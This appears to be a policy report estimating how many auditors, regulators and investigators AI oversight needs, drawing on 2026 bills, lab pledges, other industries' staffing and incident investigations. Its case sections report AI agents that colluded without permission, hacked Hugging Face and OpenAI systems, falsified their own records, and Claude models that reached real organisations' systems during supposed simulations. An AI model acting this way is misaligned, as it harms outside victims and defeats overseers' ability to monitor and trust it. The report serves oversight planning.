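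The report would create work in other roles too. State officials would license verifiers and could order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, and judges would hear any challenge from the developer. Incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

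Developers would pay the auditors, although the experts suggest that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself. They also recommend a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than the officials who supervise the auditors. These proposals bind no one until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but his statement, as quoted by CalMatters, does not mention audits.

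### Bills in Congress

No federal statute yet requires this work. The bill closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing risk assessments among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the size of the developer. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such orders would probably be rare, but the secretary would need staff who could establish the facts within days.

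Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, and Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original co-sponsors, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict, so a developer might still face a separate audit in a demanding state. Some audit hours could count toward both regimes, however. SB 813, for example, tells California's agency to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable.

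The rewrite would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors would have to judge how much of the research AI is doing. METR's attempt to answer a similar question at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which suggests these audits would be slow. Even with the new majorities, the bill's prospects are uncertain because Donald Trump, who favours voluntary safeguards, remains president.

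The American AI Security Act would create a different job, reviewing models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before its first release, and again after any substantial modification. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to adopt their recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

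Under this last rule, understaffing can let models through without a completed review. Suppose the NSA has three teams, each able to review one model at a time, and developers submit 48 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, the teams can complete about 36, and the other 12 can be released without a completed review. If each review takes the full 60 days, the teams can complete about 18, and the other 30 can be released. Nobody would have judged those models safe, but the law would still treat them much like models that had passed.

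If an unfinished review blocked release instead, the same shortage of reviewers would delay new models, including useful ones, and security fixes. But developers would then have a reason to lobby for more reviewers, whereas under the bill they gain time when reviewers fall behind. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government is developing a voluntary scheme to test models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners.

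Other bills would create oversight work indirectly. Two in Crowell & Moring's survey, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers or operators, and those cases would go to judges. Another bill, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, so the agency would have to recruit staff before development could resume.

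### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If each company hires one auditor, there will be six audit engagements of unknown length. The accord is voluntary, so a company could break its pledge to appoint an auditor without breaking the law.

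The embedded-evaluator pledges have produced more visible results. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made evaluators inside the labs the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Both companies had announced agreements before the end of November.

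By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication. Its other partnerships are less advanced. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish, and work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage.

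Clubic reports that an information barrier separates METR's embedded team from METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic, who cannot see the team's work. An evaluation organisation with several clients may therefore need a separate team for each, and so more staff, even if one group of experts could in principle cover them all.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each is doing. Apollo is testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is carrying out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.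 Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so part of its work is more like research support than an audit. OpenAI calls this a first phase and links it to its commitments under the accord.

So far, METR is known to have six people at Anthropic and Apollo six at OpenAI, twelve in total. Krell, the critic of the Anthropic arrangement, told Global Security Mag that the real test is whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as the models become more capable. The terms Reuters describes cover access and publication but don't set the number of evaluators.

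The companies choose their evaluators and sometimes cover their costs. The law could reduce this conflict of interest but has not removed it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers bill for AI use, and that OpenAI supplied the credits. The cost of oversight therefore now includes AI use as well as salaries.

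### How much work a duty really creates

A legally required check may not be a good one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assessors then find it harder, he says, to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both can be right, because a law stops a company from skipping the audit, but whether the audit finds anything depends on the standard it has to meet.

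Such standards are hard to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A legislature that cannot define a good audit will tend to require something it can define, such as a signed report by a certain date. In the Illinois example, that could mean two jobs instead of twenty.

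A legal duty can also be postponed or cancelled before anyone hires for it. The EU postponed its high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to start, and a federal law that overrides state laws could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one begins. An audit firm that recruits in 2027 for work due in 2028 risks paying staff for work that is delayed or cancelled, so it may reasonably wait.

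In other respects, the laws understate future demand. California's November report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children, but its co-authors told CalMatters that a system of accredited auditors would make it easier to test for those as well. Those tests would require different staff. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues want assessments to draw on experts in fields including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. Demand may also spread to more countries, since nearly 30 have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

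The table lists the recurring tasks by role. "Proposal" marks California's November recommendations, which still need legislation. Most entries are for auditors and regulators. The only entry for investigators is a proposal, and no entry includes a required number of staff.

| Role | Recurring task | How often | From | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | Test models that US developers choose to share before release | Each model, up to 30 days | Framework ordered in 2026 | Pledge (voluntary scheme) |
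| Institute staff | Review covered models for the NSA | Each release or substantial change, 30 to 60 days | If enacted | Bill |
| Auditors | Work as embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Set by each agreement | 2026 | Pledge |
| Auditors | Serve as external auditor to the six accord companies | Not specified | 2026 | Pledge |
| Auditors | Examine some high-risk systems before sale in the EU | Each system | December 2027 and August 2028 | Law |
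| Auditors | Audit large developers' compliance in Illinois | Yearly | 2028 | Law |
| Auditors | Report methods and funding to California, once approved | Yearly | 2028 at the earliest | Law |
| Auditors | Audit developers under the FRONTIER Act | Not settled | If enacted | Bill |
| Auditors | Assess models as licensed verifiers in California | Continuously | If enacted | Proposal |
| Regulators | Supervise general-purpose models in the EU | Continuously | August 2026 | Law |
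| Regulators | Handle incident reports in three US states | Each incident | 2026 in California, 2027 in New York and Illinois | Law |
| Regulators | Assess developers in New York and publish a report | Yearly | 2027 | Law |
| Regulators | Approve verifiers and maintain the auditor register in California | Continuously | 2027 | Law |
| Regulators | Check high-risk systems on sale in the EU | Continuously | December 2027 and August 2028 | Law |
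| Investigators | Investigate after an emergency shutdown in California | Each order | If enacted | Proposal |
| Judges | Hear challenges to shutdown orders in California | Each challenge | If enacted | Proposal |
| Judges | Decide claims over hacking by AI agents | Each case | If enacted | Bill |

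## Comparisons with nuclear safety, aviation, finance and medicine

AI laws rarely set staff numbers, but regulators in older industries have had to set them in their budgets each year. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine regulatory regimes from such industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* and concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

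### Who does the checking in nine industries

Eight of the nine regimes are American. They cover medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, the safety certification of civil aircraft, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

Stein and colleagues expect an industry's need for auditing to depend on seven "demand-side" factors. Most are hard to measure directly, so the researchers use proxies.

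| Demand-side factor | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of the technical standards, and the share still in draft |
| Harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index, which is high when a few firms hold most of the market |
| Cost of verifying claims | How invasive the tests are |
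| Sensitivity of information | Strictest secrecy rules that apply |
| Specialised skill | Typical salary |

They score each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and average the scores. Nuclear cybersecurity scores highest at 2.66, ahead of aviation at 2.43 and medical devices at 2.29. Accounting and radio devices share the lowest score, 1.43. Regulators tend to do more of the auditing themselves where failures could be severe, information is secret and a few firms dominate. Some of the proxies are crude. For example, the score for harm to outsiders from medical software comes from the register's entry on accidents involving dangerous goods.

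Advanced AI scores from 1.7 to 2.86 because nobody knows how dangerous or concentrated the industry will be. That range starts just above credit ratings (1.5) and ends above nuclear cybersecurity, so the scores don't establish which industry AI most resembles.

Stein and colleagues compare auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A public body can insist on access and doesn't need the company's fees, but it expands slowly. Private auditors chosen by the company can expand quickly, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want the next contract. That incentive is weaker when a public body appoints them, but appointing them takes time. A company's internal auditors know its products best and are the least independent.

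These comparisons lead to a three-step rule for dividing the work. A government first judges how critical an audit is from how severe and uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify the company's claims and how sensitive the information is. It keeps critical audits for itself or for auditors it appoints. For the rest, it then asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms. Finally, it chooses the auditors whose strengths match the job.

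Under the rule, public bodies run the AI tests that require access to a model's inner workings and bear on national security. Private auditors, under public supervision, review company governance, carry out most security audits and run standardised tests.

### How the estimate is built

Stein and colleagues use these regimes to estimate the number of auditing staff for AI. They divide the auditing staff at each American regulator by the industry's annual revenue, then multiply by $25 billion, their figure for US generative AI revenue in 2024.

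The aviation figure depends on many assumptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed 5,140 people in its Flight Standards division in its 2021 workforce plan. Stein and colleagues assume that these staff are split evenly among three areas, one of which is certification and inspection. They subtract a fifth of that group for enforcement, which leaves about 1,370 people. A similar calculation adds 452 from the aircraft certification division, for a total of 1,822. US commercial aircraft revenue is about $63 billion a year, so the FAA has 28.9 auditing staff per billion dollars. Multiplying that by 25 gives 723, and the published range is 600 to 900.

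| Regime | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 2 | About 0 | Under 30 |

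The nuclear figure is too unreliable to use. Dividing 36 staff by the stated revenue of $0.36 billion gives 100 per billion, not 66.7, which would raise the AI figure to 2,500. That revenue is also a rough estimate of the nuclear cybersecurity market rather than the plants' electricity revenue, and such a small denominator inflates the ratio. The power-grid figure has the same weakness. Without these two figures, aviation and medical devices give a range of 100 to 900, which still supports the conclusion that AI needs hundreds of people.

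The accounting figure is misleadingly low. It includes two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who deal with the budget and board of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but not the several hundred employees of the PCAOB itself. Congress created the PCAOB, a nonprofit, in 2002 to inspect audit firms after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. A government that leaves AI audits to private firms may therefore still need a sizeable body to inspect those firms.

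For their second method, Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work it takes to audit one model. The estimates are for one to three years ahead and assume the risks prove high. Each of four kinds of evaluation would take 10 to 100 people working for a month: expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model, deeper searches for hidden capabilities, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its wider effects. The total is 40 to 400 person-months, or about 3 to 33 full-time equivalents per model. With ten new models a year, these evaluations alone would employ 33 to 333 people. The top of that range supports the first method's estimate, but only weakly, because the range is so wide. Some of the experts work for organisations that could gain from a larger audit market.

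Stein and colleagues call their figures "initial, rough approximations" and acknowledge that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily match the demand for audits. The figures describe how regulators staff other industries but don't measure whether the audits work. Applying an understaffed regulator's ratio to AI would therefore reproduce the shortage.

### Inspectors at reactors and banks

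More recent figures for nuclear safety show that inspectors are a minority of the staff who oversee reactors. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requests 280 full-time equivalents to inspect 95 operating power reactors, or about 2.9 per reactor. Its whole programme for operating reactors, which also covers 29 smaller facilities, would have 1,276 full-time equivalents, or 13.4 per power reactor. Inspectors make up 22 per cent of that total, and their colleagues review changes to the plants, examine operators, do research, write rules and train staff. A new AI regulator that budgeted only for people to run tests would probably leave out most of the staff it needed.

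A nuclear plant typically has two resident inspectors on site (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Big banks have had far larger resident teams. In 2012, Thomas Curry, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told the Senate that about 65 of its examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. They did not prevent traders in the bank's London office from losing more than $6 billion that year. Still, a frontier AI developer probably needs a team closer in size to the bank's than to the nuclear plant's, because much of the evidence is in records, software and decisions spread across the company.

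How a regulator works also determines whom it hires. Stein and colleagues reproduce the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's comparison of how many lawyers and how many monitors, the staff who monitor companies, work at each agency. Monitors make up 93 per cent of the two groups combined at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency but 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission, which relies more on investigating and suing companies. California's proposal for continuous assessment would therefore shift hiring towards technical examiners.

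Staffing ratios can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. In its budget, the NRC requests 40 fewer oversight posts than the year before and attributes the cut to streamlined inspections, not fewer reactors. Nilsen describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though officials told her it would spare resident inspectors. Former NRC chair Allison MacFarlane warned her about weaker independent oversight, citing self-inspections that missed safety problems before the Fukushima disaster.

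The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the NRC had new powers to hire directly and to pay more flexibly, but had used neither by July 2026. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. A staffing ratio would not show this loss of expertise because it counts veterans and beginners equally.

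### The Boeing 737 MAX and the rating agencies

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, so it needs fewer engineers of its own. It relied heavily on this arrangement for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

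An international panel of aviation regulators reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties. Boeing alone had almost as many of these employees as the 1,822 auditing staff that Stein and colleagues count across the FAA. Their ratio leaves out such employees, so it understates how much checking aviation requires.

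Delegation reduces the number of officials a regulator needs for routine checks. But the regulator still needs officials who know the technology well enough to notice when a change has made a routine item dangerous, and who have time to investigate. The same would apply to a government that relied on AI developers' own tests or on licensed verifiers. More officials might still have missed the problem with MCAS because people at Boeing did not tell the regulator everything they knew, so it also needed better access to information.

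Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose which agencies to pay for ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and that it eventually downgraded 83 per cent of them. At that pace, analysts had little time for each security. But the main problem was that a strict agency could lose the client to a more lenient one, and hiring more analysts would not have solved it.

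The lesson for AI is that extra auditors add little safety if their employer depends on the goodwill of the company they audit. Industry can help pay for oversight without creating this problem. Nuclear operators and medical device makers help fund their regulators, which they can't replace with more lenient ones. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both AI institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees.

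Stein and colleagues count 30 auditors among the 47 staff of the SEC office that oversees credit rating agencies. The same staffing ratio would give frontier AI about five people. The number is low partly because the agencies produce the ratings themselves, usually for a fee from the issuer. A government that copied this ratio for AI would rely heavily on private auditors to resist similar pressure from the companies that pay them.

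### What to multiply the ratios by

Using these ratios in the headcount formula requires choosing what to count as the volume of work. The table uses the six companies that signed the White House accord. The 30 models a year, the million agents and the higher revenue figure of $250 billion are invented.

| What is counted | Ratio borrowed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 developers | 2 resident inspectors per nuclear plant | 12 |
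| 6 developers | 13.4 staff in all roles per reactor | 81 |
| 6 developers | 65 resident examiners at one big bank | 390 |
| 30 models | 2.9 inspectors per reactor | 88 |
| 30 models | 13.4 staff in all roles per reactor | 403 |
| $25 billion in revenue | Medical devices, 6.54 per $1 billion | 164 |
| $25 billion in revenue | Aviation, 28.92 per $1 billion | 723 |
| $250 billion in revenue | Medical devices, 6.54 per $1 billion | 1,635 |
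| $250 billion in revenue | Aviation, 28.92 per $1 billion | 7,230 |
| 1 million deployed agents | 2.9 inspectors per reactor | 2.9 million |

The last row shows the absurd result of counting every copy of a product as a new reactor. No regulator treats mass-produced goods this way. For radio devices, private laboratories test a design, and the manufacturer can then sell many copies. Agents built on the same model share many of its faults, so the number of distinct designs matters more than the number of agents. If inspectors spent one day a year on one agent in every thousand, a million agents would require 8,000 hours a year, which is five people's work.

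Revenue is also a poor guide to how many staff are needed. If customers use the same models ten times as much, revenue may rise tenfold with no new models to test. Revenue is a rough indicator of how many people a failure could affect, and so of how thorough the tests should be, but the staff needed to test 30 models thoroughly would not grow in proportion to sales.

Developers and models are the better units because most checks in laws and pledges apply to them. On that basis, the six companies would need between a dozen and about 400 public staff. The lower figure covers only people on site, with nobody to analyse what they find, so 80 to 400 is more plausible for an industry of this size. That range excludes private auditors, judges and the regulators of products built on the models. If a hundred companies developed models that needed the same scrutiny, the nuclear ratio that counts all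 roles would give 1,340 public staff.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI changes much faster than the things established regulators inspect. American nuclear plants are about 42 years old on average, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Nuclear regulators also review changes, however, and the NRC expects to handle 522 licence amendments and exemptions in the 2027 budget year, between five and six per reactor. An AI regulator could also budget by the number of changes instead of the number of companies. But a change to a reactor usually affects one system, while retraining a model can alter its behaviour everywhere. Some updates would therefore need a review more like that for a new licence than for an amendment, and staffing ratios drawn from reactor regulation are probably too low for them.

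There are also very few frontier developers, so any ratio of staff per company is unreliable. A regulator needs specialists in biology, hacking and model behaviour even if it oversees only one company. For example, with five specialities and three people in each, it would need 15 people for two developers and perhaps not many more for six. Stein and colleagues see the small number of developers as an advantage, because a public body can handle a few audits itself without relying on a large private market. This is reasonable for workload, but it doesn't remove the risk that officials go easy on the few companies likely to offer them their next job, a conflict of interest that Stein and colleagues also mention.

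The hardest objection to answer is that AI is general-purpose. An aircraft inspector knows what an aircraft is for, but the same AI model may give medical advice, write software and manage a warehouse. Existing regulators can oversee some of these uses. Medical-device reviewers can check a diagnostic system, for example, and aviation engineers can check a flight-planning tool. This work still requires staff, spread across many agencies. Stein and colleagues exclude product audits from their analysis, so their estimate covers only the people who oversee the models. No comparable industry exists from which to estimate the staff needed to oversee their uses.

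These ratios all come from workforces in which people did most of the checking, so automating much of that work would lower them. The NRC is already requesting money to use AI in licensing, oversight and rulemaking, so its ratio may soon reflect some automation.

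## Case reports: who investigated and judged AI failures in 2026

The NRC is still budgeting for AI tools, but the people who investigated AI failures in 2026 already depended on them, because AI agents leave records of their work that are too long for a small team to read in full. The reports on these failures show how many investigators took part, for how long and with what access, which gives a first measurement of the human hours one investigation takes. They also show how much the investigators had to leave out.

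### Three people at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test of hacking ability and had worked together without permission. Platformer describes the outside investigators as two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms this and adds that Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, worked under contract to METR, so the team can also be described as two METR employees and a contractor.

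The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits (18 person-days), and published their report on 26 August. They also drafted and revised the report elsewhere. If all three had worked on each of the 28 days between the agreement and publication, the total would be 84 person-days. The investigation therefore took roughly a tenth to two-fifths of one person's 200-day working year.

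The team had far more material than it could read. About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending 30 seconds on each of the roughly 63,000 text messages would take 525 hours, more than three times what three people work in six ordinary days. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 130,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 people.

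AI agents therefore did more than 99 per cent of the reading, but this does not count as an automation share under this report's definition, because the quality of their work was often unacceptable. Wijk and colleagues describe one analysis agent that missed a large amount of data when making a figure and another that invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the three people could check. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and one described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

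The investigators had a further reason for doubt because they used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but couldn't rule them out. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

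Checking the AI tools against a decent human-read sample would have taken perhaps ten people for the same four weeks, and more if they also wanted to interview staff. Eighty would have been too many, since no human team would read every transcript. But reading even one in fifty in full would take about 2,600 hours on the same assumptions, nearly four times what the three investigators could have worked in 84 eight-hour days between them.

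### What the extra visits added

The table shows what the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | No confident conclusions, because nobody on the team knew how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity still missing |
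| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90 per cent of activity on the main message board covered, and first evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts it had shared covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. Some agents had tampered with their records, but this was discovered only on the last visit. The tampering bears directly on whether the agents tried to hide what they did.

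These visits complicate Krell's argument that better access requires more people. The number of transcripts more than quadrupled between the second and third visits, but the team stayed at three people. AI did the extra reading, and OpenAI helped by raising the team's usage limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no fee, but the $400,000 in AI credits from OpenAI came to about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. A public investigator independent of the company would need to spend more on computing than on staff for the case.

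The investigators still had limited access. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data from the company. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### The questions nobody outside could ask

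Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a start date of 26 June, but say that nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Their agreement listed seven questions, all about the models and what they did. It excluded the agents' earlier misconduct in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's safeguards and how it handled the incident.

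Some of the most useful evidence about staffing falls outside those questions. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and saw that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI adds that its incident response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the messages were.

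The warning reached OpenAI's on-call staff, and more staff with the same instructions might well have made the same decision. An air accident investigator would want to know what the on-call staff had learned to treat as an emergency, whether they had the authority to stop a valuable experiment, and what would have happened to them if they had stopped it without cause. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes, but its outside investigators had no mandate to ask these questions.

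OpenAI has since changed the duties of its staff. It wants its monitoring system to notify them within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts now page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Keeping one person from each team at a desk around the clock would take the equivalent of about 16 full-time staff, though a pager rota needs far fewer. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the June alert also came in time.

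The three outsiders were only part of the workforce on this case. OpenAI mobilised teams from across the company, along with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, which assisted the lawyers. KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim, had found more than 17,000 automated actions in its own records. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face too. Counting only METR's team therefore greatly understates how much skilled labour one serious incident uses. A public investigator would also try to hire people like CrowdStrike's experts.

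OpenAI was not required to give METR access. The investigators write in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important to those conclusions without the report disclosing it. Even so, future invitations depend partly on how the developer felt about the last report, and a larger team would have the same problem.

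### Tests that attacked real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

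On 23 July, Anthropic began using AI to search 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents the next day. But in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet begun, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, dating from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need about 1.5 million hours, or nearly 960 years of full-time work. No plausible expansion of the workforce would let people do that review themselves. People can test the search, for example by checking a random sample of the transcripts it dismissed, and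 the missed set from July shows why they should.

Anthropic also changed its explanation after a longer study. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. The longer study included rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. Finding out what had happened in three cases took no more than a day, but explaining it took weeks of specialist work.

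METR's investigation of these incidents has better terms than its work at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. If METR again assigned three people full time, they would spend 120 person-days over eight weeks, compared with 18 to 84 on the Hugging Face case. The models in the four incidents worked alone, so the larger effort would go to simpler events. This suggests that the OpenAI investigation was short because METR was given little time, not because the questions were easy.

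### Who checks the evaluators?

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, and neither company noticed the open connection. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. According to The Record, the incidents add to questions about liability, disclosure and how well companies contain their models.

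Irregular is carrying out its own investigation, and Anthropic has set new requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. Both steps are sensible, but they leave one private party checking another under contract. When METR investigates, one evaluator examines a failure in another's tests, which is closer to peer review than supervision.

The UK's AI Security Institute has had a similar problem. It reported that agents had behaved in unsanctioned ways during its own cyber tests, including in tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic excluded that case from its assessment of the four incidents and says it will study the transcripts separately. The institute was therefore examining a failure in its own tests, and the second review will come from the company that made the model. The institute deserves credit for publishing the incident, and its staff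 know the test better than anyone, but they also have a stake in whether the test is found to have been adequately contained.

Overseeing evaluators probably wouldn't take many people. Suppose 20 organisations run dangerous tests, and two security specialists spend two working weeks a year inspecting each one's test environments. That is 400 person-days a year, or two full-time equivalents. Inspections after every major change would multiply the figure, but it would still depend on the number of test environments rather than the number of people using AI. The inspectors would need to be good at breaking out of systems, a skill that Irregular, the institutes and the developers are also hiring for.

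### A standing investigation board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It has no regulatory role and can only recommend changes, so it is free to criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The table compares its position with that of the team at OpenAI. The NTSB figures are approximate.

| | Team at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
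| Staff | 3 | About 400 |
| Caseload | One incident | Well over 1,000 accidents a year, mostly involving small aircraft |
| Time | Four weeks | Often 12 to 24 months for a major accident |
| Access | What OpenAI agreed to share | Subpoenas, and a legal duty on operators to preserve wreckage and records |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with the company | The board decides |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board publishes its findings and the probable cause |

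At about 1,500 cases a year, the NTSB has roughly a quarter of a full-time employee per case, which is within the range estimated above for the Hugging Face investigation. But most of the NTSB's cases are light-aircraft accidents, many of which need little more than one investigator working part-time. By the NTSB's standards, one of the most serious AI incidents so far was therefore staffed like a minor accident, whereas the board assigns a whole team to an airliner crash.

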